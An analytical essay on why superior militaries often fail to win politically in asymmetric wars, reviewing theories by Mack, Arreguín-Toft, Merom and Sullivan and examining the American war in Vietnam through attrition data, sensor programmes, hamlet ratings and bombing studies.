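# Battlefield Superiority and Political Victory in Asymmetric and Irregular Wars

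## What battlefield superiority and political victory mean, and why they come apart

In an asymmetric war, one side has far greater military and economic resources than the other. Many asymmetric wars are also irregular, meaning that at least one side avoids open battle and fights instead for the control or allegiance of a population. France in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan all fought such wars, won most of the engagements, and withdrew without achieving their aims. Political scientists have debated why for decades. The debate is now relevant to artificial intelligence because armies have begun to use AI to find targets and may one day have superhuman AI, which would outperform the best human experts at most intellectual tasks, including planning, intelligence analysis and persuasion. A more capable army can correct military failings but may be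 able to do little about political ones.

Battlefield superiority is a side's ability to win most engagements and destroy whatever it can find, while losing less than the enemy. Political victory means achieving the aims a side fought for, in a form that lasts after the fighting. The distinction goes back at least to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, treated war as an instrument of policy. A government fights to impose its will on an opponent, so ground taken and enemies killed matter only as far as they serve that purpose.

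Military writers sort success by level. A tactical success is a win in a battle, and an operational success is a win in a campaign, a linked series of battles in one theatre. A strategic success brings the aims of the war closer. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) places tactics, strategy and grand strategy (the use of all of a state's resources, including its armies) on a single continuum of means for compelling another party to do one's will.

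Success at one level of war does not always carry over to the next. In 1957 General Massu's troops broke up the network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, in the city of Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. France still gave up the war within four years. Mack (1975) argues in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that Massu's methods, which included widespread torture, helped provoke the opposition in France that ended the war. A small defeat can also have large political effects. When the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, overran the French base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the battle involved only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but it ended the French government's political ability to continue the war.

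### When to call a war won

Because a political victory has to last, whether a war counts as won depends on when someone judges it. Arreguín-Toft (2005) expanded his article into a book of the same title, which its publisher advertised as explaining how the United States had won its war in Afghanistan in a few months when the Soviet Union had lost there after a decade. The book also seems to count the American war as a win. Its percentages for each half-century imply that the stronger side won 141 of 198 asymmetric wars up to 1999, and its percentage for the whole period to 2003 implies 143 of 200. The two extra wars are presumably Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, which Arreguín-Toft left out of the half-century figures because the new period was less than five years old, so he must have counted both as wins in the overall total.

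A later RAND study dates the early stages of the Afghan insurgency from 2002, the year of the supposed win, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Later events can also change a verdict in the stronger side's favour. The appendix to the 2001 article lists the Tamil rebellion, dated 1983 to 1990, as a war the stronger side failed to win, but Sri Lanka's government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

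### Two centuries of asymmetric wars

The 2001 article covers 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, most of them from the Correlates of War project, a standard academic list of wars. Arreguín-Toft measures a side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counts the war as asymmetric if the result is still at least five times the weaker side's figure. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, which gives a ratio of roughly 50 to 1 after the American figure is halved.

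The stronger side usually wins, but it has won less often over time. The table combines the book's win rates with the article's count of wars in which the two sides fought in opposite ways.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

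Lindley and Schildkraut found a similar decline in their own database. States that started wars won more than 70 percent of them before 1900, but only about a third since 1945.

However, Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures of the stronger side, so the Korean War is among the failures. His measure of strength also does not include technology or skill. His appendix lists the Six-Day War of 1967 as a war that the stronger side failed to win, so he must have counted Israel's more populous Arab opponents as stronger. The failures behind the falling win rate therefore include both superior armies that failed politically and larger armies that lost on the battlefield.

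### Six explanations

For the wars in which the better army did fail, the literature offers six main explanations:

1. Unequal stakes: the war decides survival for the weaker side but is one interest among many for the stronger.
2. Mismatched strategies: the weaker side fights in a way that the stronger side's methods cannot reach.
3. The identification problem: the stronger army has difficulty telling fighters from the civilians among whom they live.
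4. Lost legitimacy: people do not accept that the authority the army is fighting for has a right to rule them.
5. The client government's own interests: the local government that the foreign power supports wants different things from its patron.
6. Aims that need compliance: the stronger side can get what it wants only if the loser goes on cooperating.

These overlap, and a single lost war can show most of them.

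### Unequal stakes

Mack finished most of his article in the last years of the Vietnam War. He asked why the foreign power gives up, and largely set aside how guerrillas survive. He starts from the premise that insurgents cannot invade the country occupying theirs. That country can always raise more troops at home and send them out, so the insurgents cannot defeat it militarily. They can only destroy its political capability to carry on.

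The same fact makes the stakes unequal. The war is total for people under occupation but limited for the occupier, where full mobilisation is politically impossible and at first seems unnecessary because everyone expects a quick win. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam came to less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. Military spending takes automatic priority in a war of survival, but in a limited war it has to compete with everything else a society wants, and those who lose out start to ask why. Conscripts ask the same question about risking their lives. Moral objections also gain force, because people question the means less when they believe their own survival is at issue. Mack notes that the British public showed no outrage at the firebombing of Dresden, whereas American bombing in Vietnam met widespread protest. Occupation also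 tends to unite local groups that had been at odds.

The insurgents' task is then to remain visibly undefeated while inflicting steady losses. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's version from 1969: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." He distinguishes direct costs (dead soldiers and lost equipment) from indirect ones (division at home), and holds that direct costs matter strategically only when they turn into indirect ones. If the occupier spreads its troops out to hold territory, they become vulnerable, and if it concentrates them, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops eases both problems but adds to the burden at home. The weaker side wins this way by holding out until the other side decides the war is no longer worth fighting.

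Algeria fits the argument well. A few days after fighting broke out in 1954, France's interior minister, François Mitterrand, said the only possible negotiation was war. France eventually deployed 400,000 men. Seven and a half years after the fighting began, President de Gaulle conceded all of the rebels' original demands and some new ones, with the support of most French voters.

Mack acknowledged that his argument has limits. The process needs time, and the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 before it could start. Moscow also saw a serious security interest in both countries, and Mack accepts that a stronger interest means more resistance to withdrawal. He could not generalize about outside pressure, such as the American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands over its war in Indonesia. He called his account a "pre-theoretical perspective"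 and doubted that any model could cover every case.

Mack thought open societies were more susceptible to this kind of exhaustion, but he denied that openness was the root cause, since elites in a dictatorship also fight over resources. His example was Portugal, then a dictatorship at war in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Before the article was published, a coup had overthrown the regime and the new government had dropped its claim to the colonies.

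Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, returns to regime type as the main explanation, using France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam as cases. Merom argues, in a passage that Arreguín-Toft's 2005 review identifies as the core of the book, that democracies fail because they find it extremely hard to escalate to the level of brutality needed to win. Part of the public will not accept its own side's casualties, an articulate minority will not accept the army's violence against others, and no policy satisfies both. Merom also doubts that motivation decides these wars. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) quotes him asking whether Algerians, Palestinians or Lebanese Shiites were really more motivated than Tibetans or Kurds.

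This is a good objection to the idea that high stakes are enough for the weaker side to win. It is less effective against Mack's argument, which mostly concerns the stronger side's low stakes, because China regards Tibet as its own territory and so its stakes there are high. Merom's own thesis has trouble explaining Portugal and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan. Arreguín-Toft adds that regimes change in wartime, since democracies restrict liberties and dictatorships sometimes loosen restrictions. He also argues that controlling information helps a government only if its people would otherwise think the war unjust.

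### Arreguín-Toft's objection, and mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft reads Mack as claiming that relative power determines relative interest, which determines political vulnerability. He disputes this argument on three points.

He argues that power is a poor guide to interest. A strong state may act as if its survival were at stake when it is not. Britain went to war against two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it thought its empire depended on India, India on the sea route round the Cape, and that route on control of southern Africa. American leaders followed a similar chain of reasoning about Vietnam. A state's resolve can also grow after a war begins, as Moscow's did in Afghanistan.

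Political vulnerability takes time to build up, and unequal stakes do not explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last for years. Mack's answer was that guerrilla warfare prolongs wars. Arreguín-Toft replies that weak sides do not always fight as guerrillas, and that some guerrillas lose quickly.

Finally, he argues that if power determines interest, wars with similar power ratios should turn out much the same in any period. Instead, the weaker side has won more and more of them over time.

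The objection about interests seems weaker than it did at first, because Mack allowed that interests vary and wrote that the beliefs of the war's opponents at home about what is at stake are what count, whether or not those beliefs are true.

The objection about timing is stronger, and Arreguín-Toft builds his own theory on it. He agrees that domestic opposition drove the United States out of Vietnam, but argues that such opposition decides a war only when victory takes longer than the public expected. In his theory, the combination of the two sides' strategies determines how long victory takes.

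He divides strategies into direct approaches, which target the enemy's armed forces and so its capacity to fight, and indirect approaches, which target its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, which requires a supportive population and a sanctuary where fighters can rest, train and resupply beyond the stronger side's reach. The stronger side's indirect approach is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly at the expense of civilians. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's power, so it should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the weaker side avoids or absorbs the stronger side's attacks and the war drags on.

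The overall record supports him. The stronger side won 76 percent of wars where the two sides' approaches matched, and the weaker side won 63 percent of wars where they differed. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.69 years on average, while those with differing approaches lasted 4.86. He explains the trend by what armies learned after 1945. The great powers built mechanised forces for a war in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Cuba copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China.

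The theory explains the recent defeats much less well, however. Opposite approaches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 percent of wars. At his win rates, that shift would raise the stronger side's failure rate from about 26 to about 33 percent, but the actual rate rose from 11.8 to 51.2 percent. His appendix lists 23 wars since 1950 that the stronger side failed to win. He codes 12 of them as matching and only 7 as opposite, and gives no code for the other 4. The 12 include Algeria, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and Vietnam, although a footnote in the same article classes Vietnam as opposite.

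Arreguín-Toft and Merom also disagree about brutality. Arreguín-Toft accepts that it can defeat guerrillas militarily but argues, citing Algiers, that it invariably backfires when the goal is long-term political control. If he is right, a democracy that overcame its scruples about brutality would still not achieve the political victory that Merom thinks those scruples prevent.

### Civilians, legitimacy and client governments

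The identification problem arises because guerrillas look like everyone else when they are not fighting. An army that strikes on poor information kills bystanders, and Arreguín-Toft notes that such deaths tend to stimulate resistance. The army then has more enemies and fewer people willing to talk to it. Firepower cannot make up for this, because the army needs information that the guerrillas' neighbours have. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built his theory of violence in civil wars around this shortage of information. He argues that an armed group can punish selectively only where people inform, and that people inform where the group has enough control to protect them. Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter model insurgency as a contest over whether civilians will share what they know with the government, and researchers have tested this idea in Iraq.

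An authority has legitimacy when people accept its right to rule them for reasons other than fear or payment. An army that attacked only fighters could still lack legitimacy, because people may object to who rules them as well as how. According to Mack, the first wave of French repression in Algeria gave the militants the mass following they had failed to win themselves. France then offered some of the political concessions the rebels had originally asked for, but by then their demands had grown.

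A foreign power that does not plan to stay has to leave someone in charge. This is usually a client government, a local government that depends on the foreign power, its patron, for money and troops but has its own interests. The patron wants honest officials and a competent army. The client's leaders may need corrupt officials to keep their supporters loyal, and they may fear that a competent army could stage a coup. The patron can threaten to leave, but the threat is hard to believe when the client's survival is the aim of the war. In South Vietnam, officials embezzled supplies meant for fortified villages, and many of the people who had been forced to move there turned to the insurgents. The fullest evidence comes from Afghanistan between 2001 and 2021.

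### Aims that need the loser's compliance

*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) distinguishes aims that the stronger side can achieve by force alone from aims that require the loser to comply. An army can seize a province or remove a government whether or not the loser agrees, but making a state change its policy requires the loser to act differently and to keep doing so. Military strength matters most for the first kind of aim, while tolerance for losses matters most for the second. Since a government can count an enemy's tanks more easily than it can judge how much that enemy will endure, strong states are more likely to underestimate what victory will require when their aims depend on compliance.

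Sullivan's figures for military interventions by major powers fit this. According to the summary of her 2008 follow-up article on the Scholars Strategy Network page *Patricia L. Sullivan*, interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main political aim. UNC Public Policy describes her 2012 book as reporting that strong states almost always succeed when they use ground forces to take territory or overthrow a foreign regime.

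The distinction helps explain Afghanistan, where the aim changed. Removing the Taliban government took a few months of military force, but keeping a different government in place required millions of Afghans to cooperate with it for years. Both verdicts on the war can be correct because they apply to different aims. However, governments choose their aims and may attempt regime change mainly where they expect it to be easy, so the difference in aims may not explain the whole gap in success rates.

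### Outlasting: an illustration

Unequal stakes can outweigh battlefield superiority, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side quits once its total losses exceed its stake in the war. The strong side has a stake of 10 and loses 2 a year, so it can last 5 years. The weak side has a stake of 100 and loses 10 a year, so it can last 10 years.

| Case | Strong side lasts | Weak side lasts | Result |
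|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 / 2 = 5 years | 100 / 10 = 10 years | Weak side outlasts |
| Weak side's cost doubles to 20 | 5 years | 100 / 20 = 5 years | Tie |
| Strong side's cost falls to 0.5 | 10 / 0.5 = 20 years | 10 years | Strong side outlasts |

At the starting point, the strong side inflicts five times the loss it suffers but still gives up first, because the weak side's stake is ten times as large. To win, the strong side needs a ratio of losses greater than the ratio of stakes, here ten to one. It can increase the enemy's losses or reduce its own, and in this arithmetic multiplying the enemy's losses by a given factor has the same effect as dividing its own by that factor.

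In real wars the two routes differ because a side's stake can change during the fighting. Arreguín-Toft attributes part of North Vietnam's resolve to anger at American bombing. If doubling the weak side's yearly losses also raised its stake from 100 to 150, it would last 7.5 years and would again outlast the strong side. The weak side can also limit its losses by withdrawing to a sanctuary and fighting less, and an outside ally can bear some of them. The example treats each side as one person with one threshold, although Mack's argument is about factions inside the stronger country that disagree over what the war is worth. It also leaves out bargaining and the possibility that a side foresees the outcome and quits early.

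A war also ends when one side stops fighting. A strong side that can fight for 20 years can outlast an enemy that can fight for 10, but that alone does not give it a government that people accept or a client that will do what it wants.

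## Vietnam, 1965 to 1975

The United States fought in Vietnam to secure a non-communist state in the South. War on the Rocks describes the goal as a viable and independent state below the 17th parallel, the line that had divided the country since 1954. The southern government in Saigon faced the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the regular army of North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese government in Hanoi directed both. By 1965 the communist forces were close to winning, and President Lyndon Johnson sent in American ground troops.

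The United States did not try to overthrow the government in Hanoi, and it never let its army invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, relied instead on attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. Once losses overtook replacements, which planners called the crossover point, the enemy's forces would shrink until its leaders saw that they could not win. Westmoreland thought this feasible because he was fighting "an enemy with relatively limited manpower," as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War*.

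*The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) describes three ways American officials hoped attrition would end the war. The insurgents might fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. Hanoi might accept a compromise, as the communist side had in Korea in 1953. Or the Soviet Union, tired of paying for the war, might press Hanoi to stop. All three depended on Hanoi having a breaking point that American forces could reach without unacceptable losses. Officials thought Hanoi had one because it could give up the South and still keep its own state in the North.

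### The war games of 1964

Johnson's advisers had at first hoped to avoid a ground war. In March 1964 Johnson approved a strategy of "graduated pressure", under which the United States would raid and bomb North Vietnam in small, rising steps until Hanoi stopped supporting the insurgents. The Pentagon tested the strategy that year in two war games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II.

According to an essay published by the Hoover Institution, specialists on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government in war games. When the American side bombed to signal its resolve, they sent large numbers of regular soldiers into South Vietnam, drawing American ground troops into the war. The games ended after five simulated years with 500,000 American troops in the country and little hope of success. The games' conclusions attributed this result to the enemy's sanctuaries in North Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia,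 its ability to live on meagre supplies, its habit of avoiding strong opponents, and the limits on American force. Moïse's *The War in Numbers* puts the real American peak at 543,000 troops in April 1969, about five years after the games.

William Bundy, one of the officials planning the strategy, found the conclusion "too harsh", and the games changed nothing. The Hoover Institution essay attributes this mainly to Johnson's desire for a policy that spared him a choice between war and withdrawal. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave him such a policy despite having doubts. John McNaughton, the Pentagon official who recommended a carefully limited bombing campaign in November 1964, admitted in a memo that it might turn out very badly. He also argued that the United States could keep its credibility without winning, as long as it looked like a good doctor who had done everything possible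 for a dying patient.

Officials also had more optimistic forecasts. Mueller cites a 1965 CIA assessment, which McNamara accepted, that Hanoi would probably change its strategy for a time if attacks were damaging enough and it saw no chance of an early victory. Nobody could have known for certain in 1964 which forecast was right, but the games had shown how escalation would fail, and the planners had no good answer to that problem.

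### The replacement arithmetic

Attrition could work only if the communists lost more soldiers each year than they could recruit. Estimates of their losses differ widely. Moïse reports an American claim of 851,000 killed between 1965 and 1972, or about 106,000 a year. Mueller thought 500,000 to 600,000 more likely for 1965 to 1974, or 50,000 to 60,000 a year. The Vietnamese government later reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. Even if all 1.4 million died between 1965 and 1975, the average would be about 127,000 a year.

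Population figures can be used to estimate how many potential recruits came of age each year. A 1960 census counted 15.9 million people in North Vietnam, and Mueller adds southern supporters for a total of about 20 million. In a country with a high birth rate, men turning 18 in a given year make up roughly 1 percent of the population, which implies between 159,000 and 200,000 men a year. Histories of the war often give about 200,000 for the North alone.

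| Estimate of losses | Deaths a year | Share of 159,000 new men | Share of 200,000 new men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 1965–74 | 50,000–60,000 | 31–38% | 25–30% |
| American claim, 1965–72 | 106,000 | 67% | 53% |
| Vietnamese figure, all placed in 1965–75 | 127,000 | 80% | 64% |

By every estimate, more men came of age than died. The margin was narrower than in the table, because some 18-year-olds were unfit to serve and some of the wounded never fought again. The American headquarters, Military Assistance Command Vietnam (MACV), assumed by 1967 that for every 100 enemy dead it knew of, another 35 would die of wounds or be permanently disabled. Adding them to the American claim of enemy dead gives about 144,000 losses a year, or 90 percent of the lower figure for men coming of age. Losses in 1968 were also far above the average. But Hanoi could draw on men who were already of military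 age in 1965, probably more than a million, so one year of heavy losses could not exhaust its supply. Pentagon analysts concluded during the war that exhausting it was physically impossible.

Westmoreland argued more convincingly that each time Hanoi rebuilt its units, the new men were less well trained. Viet Cong units never recovered from the Tet offensive of early 1968, when they attacked cities across South Vietnam, and North Vietnamese regulars had to do most of the large-scale fighting afterwards.

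MACV could not tell how close it was to the crossover point because its figures for both enemy losses and enemy strength were poor. Officers who reported few enemy bodies harmed their chances of promotion, and many therefore counted dead civilians as enemy dead or made numbers up. In a survey of American generals that Mueller cites, 61 percent called the body count often inflated and 26 percent called it reasonably accurate. Moïse doubts that this greatly distorted the total, because artillery, bombing and disease killed many enemy soldiers whose bodies no American saw.

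The errors in estimating enemy strength were more damaging. In 1967 MACV's intelligence chief wanted to raise the estimates of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. MACV later dropped the militia from the total. At the end of January 1968, as the Tet offensive began, it listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South. By July it had admitted that the true number had been 93,501.

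### Losses that Hanoi could control and accept

*War Without Fronts*, by the Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer, calls small-unit actions the "name of the communist game". Thayer argued that the communists largely set the level of their own losses because they started most of the fighting. They could attack when they were ready and otherwise slip away. If losses grew too heavy, they could avoid battle for some months while replacements arrived.

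The timing of American deaths suggests that the communists largely controlled the intensity of the fighting. Moïse finds four periods of especially heavy combat. In the worst, from late January to late June 1968, an average of 403 Americans died each week. Three of the four periods, including that one, coincided with communist offensives. American commanders could send out more patrols, but they could not keep the fighting at that level when the enemy chose to avoid it. The communists' control had limits, since bombing killed men who were trying to hide. They also did not always use it to save their own soldiers' lives, and in 1968 they kept attacking for months despite enormous losses.

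Mueller's main finding is that the communist side accepted unusually heavy losses. He estimated its deaths at between 2.5 and 3 percent of its prewar population. In a database of 100 international wars since 1816, he found very few countries that had lost even 2 percent in battle, and most of those were fighting for survival in the world wars. Germany and the Soviet Union each lost about 4.4 percent in the Second World War, but Japan surrendered after losing 1.4 percent. In Korea, the Chinese and North Koreans together settled after losing less than 0.2 percent. Mueller concluded that American leaders had made a reasonable mistake in expecting the communists to give up, because almost any other opponent would have done so.

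Mueller thought the breaking point might have been only a little higher, at 4 or 5 percent of the population, or might not have existed short of near-extermination. The later Vietnamese figure of 1.1 million dead makes the second possibility more likely. It is 5.5 percent of Mueller's population of 20 million, although it is a round number and includes deaths outside the years he studied.

Mueller found North Vietnam's tolerance of heavy losses puzzling, because he thought the South was far from vital to the North's survival. Richard Betts, in a comment printed with Mueller's article, replied that Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country rather than as foreign land to be gained, so its stake may have been close to absolute. Betts also preferred to talk of bending points rather than a breaking point, because Hanoi delayed its plans in 1968 and again in 1973 but never gave up its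 aim.

### Igloo White

Unable to cut the enemy's supply line on the ground, the United States tried to cut it from the air. Men and supplies travelled south on the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of some 5,600 kilometres of roads and paths, much of it under the jungle canopy of Laos. A programme called Igloo White aimed to find trucks on the trail without anyone having to see them. It worked in five steps:

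1. Aircraft dropped battery-powered sensors along the trail. Some picked up vibrations in the ground and others picked up sound.
2. The sensors sent radio signals to aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
3. Computers there recorded the signals. If a row of sensors went off one after another, analysts could work out a convoy's direction, speed and approximate size.
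4. Controllers predicted where the convoy would be next and sent aircraft to bomb that place.
5. Aircrews reported how many trucks they had hit, and the Air Force added up the reports.

The last step caused the most dispute. The Air Force claimed roughly 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71, more than some American estimates of all the trucks North Vietnam had. CIA analysts heavily discounted such claims. Reconnaissance flights found far fewer wrecks than the totals implied, and airmen joked about the missing trucks. Crews attacking at night through trees could see an explosion without knowing whether they had hit a truck.

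Irvine (2015), in *Intelligence Failures of the Vietnam War*, puts the cost of the sensor barrier at more than $1.7 billion between 1966 and 1971 and argues that there were never enough aircraft to watch and strike everything the sensors detected. The North Vietnamese also hid whole roads and river crossings under camouflage. Mahan (2021), in *Lost in Translation*, describes another device, a "people sniffer" that American troops used to find hidden soldiers by their scent. The Vietnamese misled its operators by leaving containers of urine in the jungle.

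Better sensors and more aircraft might have solved some of these problems. American aircraft already had plenty of bombs and, by Moïse's figures, dropped about 1.2 million tons on southern Laos from 1969 to 1971. The campaign must have delayed and destroyed some supplies, and it forced Hanoi to commit people to repairs and air defence. But in 1972 Hanoi could still launch its largest offensive to that date. To stop the war in the South, the United States would have had to cut the flow of supplies below the small amount the communists needed, and they could reduce that need by fighting less.

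### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Washington could not learn who governed the countryside by counting trucks and bodies. White argues in *Blind Spots* (2024) that American intelligence in Vietnam concentrated on the enemy's military capabilities and paid less attention to what local people thought. The Hamlet Evaluation System, begun in 1967, was an attempt to measure at least part of the political contest.

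Each month, American district advisers assessed the hamlets in their area on security, government services and economic conditions, and a computer compiled the results. The system had six grades. In an A hamlet, the government had all but eliminated the Viet Cong and provided schools, health care and other services. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure. In D hamlets, the Viet Cong had a significant presence at night. In E hamlets, they dominated at night, and government programmes did little even by day. The lowest grade, VC, meant open Viet Cong control. The percentages below come from Moïse's hamlet counts.

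| Date | Rated hamlets | Grade A | Grades A to C | Grade VC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 1.3% | 39.7% | 32.8% |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 2.0% | 45.0% | 32.4% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 1.5% | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 2.3% | 60.4% | 25.1% |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 3.9% | 80.9% | 5.3% |

The ratings were biased upwards because officers responsible for an area could influence its grades and had careers to protect. Saigon also left some hamlets off its lists because it had no officials there, and these were the hamlets most likely to be under Viet Cong control. Even so, Moïse considers the ratings more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. The ratings did show the losses of early 1968, and the gains of 1969 are too large for exaggeration alone to explain.

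But the gains were shallow. Under what officials called "fast-and-thin" pacification, the government tried to establish some control in as many hamlets as possible before strengthening it anywhere. Four-fifths of hamlets were reasonably secure by 1970, but fewer than one in 25 earned an A, the top grade. People in a secure hamlet might also obey the government only because the Viet Cong had been driven away. Betts thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the Americans and Saigon won the counterinsurgency war between 1968 and 1973, but he calls the victory hollow because Saigon did not use the opportunity to win people over.

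### What bombing did to the hamlets

Researchers later used the hamlet scores to test whether bombing helped. Simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot show this, because the Air Force bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the way the scores were calculated to get around this problem.

In a later version of the system, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. A hamlet with a raw score of 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one with 2.51 as a 3, although their security was almost identical. Air Force planners used the printed score as one factor in choosing targets for each week's planned strikes, and hamlets just below a rounding cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed afterwards.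 Comparing them with hamlets just above it is close to an experiment in which chance decides which hamlets are bombed.

The researchers checked for other explanations of the results. Hamlets on either side of a cutoff had looked alike before they received their scores. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them out, and falling below a cutoff had no effect. The researchers also found no sign that commanders used the scores to decide where to send ground troops.

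Bombing made the insurgency stronger. The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average level in the sample.

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack officials, local forces or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
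| People have access to primary school | −16 |
| People take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The increase in guerrilla squads is large, since only 38 percent of the observations had one. These squads consisted of local part-time fighters, so the increase cannot simply reflect regular units moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also led to more bombing, because it damaged security and so lowered a hamlet's next score. Interviews and memoirs suggest that civilian deaths were the likely reason bombing damaged security. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common strike aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target, and pilots often could not tell fighters from other villagers.

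The second part of the study compares hamlets on either side of a boundary between military regions. The Marines ran the northern region, where they put small units into villages to work with local militia and built schools, roads and clinics. The Army ran the southern region and relied more on firepower and large raids. Hamlets just inside the Marine area suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Dell and Querubin accept that other differences between the two services may have contributed. The comparison also cannot show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

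In 2011, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reached a similar conclusion about bombing. They found that strikes in September 1969 increased Viet Cong activity over the following months. To separate the effect of bombing from its causes, they used Viet Cong activity in July and August to predict which hamlets the Air Force would bomb. Dell and Querubin object that a hamlet with many insurgents in August would probably have had many in October even without bombing, so the method may attribute to bombing a difference that already existed. The rounding method avoids this problem, and the two results agree, which makes both more believable.

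Bombardment does not always have this effect. Drunken Russian soldiers often shelled Chechen villages almost at random, yet Jason Lyall found in 2009 that the shelling reduced insurgent attacks from those villages. The Vietnam estimates also cover only strikes near inhabited places, not the bombing of regular divisions in open country, against which air power was far more useful in 1972.

### The settlement of 1973 and the collapse of 1975

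The Tet offensive failed militarily, but it ended American escalation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Johnson to raise the force from 506,000 to about 732,000 by the end of 1968, which would have required calling up many reservists. Johnson agreed to only a small increase. His successor, Richard Nixon, began to withdraw troops in 1969 and left more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese.

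In the spring of 1972, after American combat troops had left, Hanoi attacked with 14 divisions, 26 independent regiments and 200 tanks. South Vietnamese troops, with heavy American air support, stopped the offensive after months of fighting but did not drive the attackers out completely. In December, American aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on the North in eleven days. Some American officers and the British counterinsurgency expert Robert Thompson later claimed that this bombing had won the war. Mueller found no convincing evidence that Hanoi was about to give in. It had adapted to every earlier escalation. After bombers destroyed the much-attacked Thanh Hoa bridge in May 1972, for example, the North Vietnamese had it working again by July.

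Hanoi and Washington reached an agreement in January 1973. Hanoi postponed its attempt to take the South, while the United States agreed to withdraw and dropped its demand that North Vietnamese units also leave. Nixon secretly promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that American forces would retaliate if Hanoi broke the agreement. Congress then banned American military operations in Indochina, which made the promise worthless, and cut aid to Saigon in 1974.

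The Americans had built the South Vietnamese army to fight like their own, with plenty of firepower, spare parts and fuel. It began to run short of ammunition and parts just as it lost American air support. When North Vietnam attacked again in 1975, Thieu's government ordered a huge retreat to more defensible lines. The retreat became a rout, and Saigon fell at the end of April. North Vietnam's leaders had apparently expected a much harder fight. Their forces fought the final campaign conventionally, with regular divisions rather than guerrillas.

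### Why the United States lost

Colonel Harry Summers argued in the early 1980s that the Army had concentrated too much on counterinsurgency and too little on the conventional war for which it was best suited. He thought American troops should have sealed off the South from North Vietnam's army and left South Vietnam's government to fight the insurgents. The events of 1975 support his argument, since no amount of village security would have stopped the North's tanks. But American troops would have had to hold such a line for as long as Hanoi was willing to attack it, and Hanoi had already accepted losses that almost no other state had borne. Mueller doubted that even an invasion of the North would have ended the war, since it might have brought in China or turned into a guerrilla war across all of Indochina.

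Andrew Krepinevich took nearly the opposite view in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He argued that the Army fought the kind of war it had prepared to fight in Europe, using firepower and large units, when it should have been protecting villagers. Dell and Querubin's results on bombing and on the Marines fit this argument well. But a better counterinsurgency may not have changed the outcome. By 1970 the Viet Cong had lost most of their hold on the countryside, and the North Vietnamese regular army that won the war did not depend on them.

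Lewis Sorley accepts much of Krepinevich's criticism of Westmoreland but argues in *A Better War* (1999) that Westmoreland's successor, General Creighton Abrams, corrected the strategy by turning to protecting the population. In Sorley's account, the war was largely won by about 1970, and Congress then squandered the victory. The hamlet ratings and the defence of 1972 give this some support. However, other historians find more continuity between the two commanders, and the bombing records suggest that the old methods continued. American aircraft dropped 633,562 tons on South Vietnam in 1969, compared with 473,038 tons in 1967. It is also hard to call the war won when the aim had been a state that could survive on its own and Saigon still needed American bombers to withstand a major attack.

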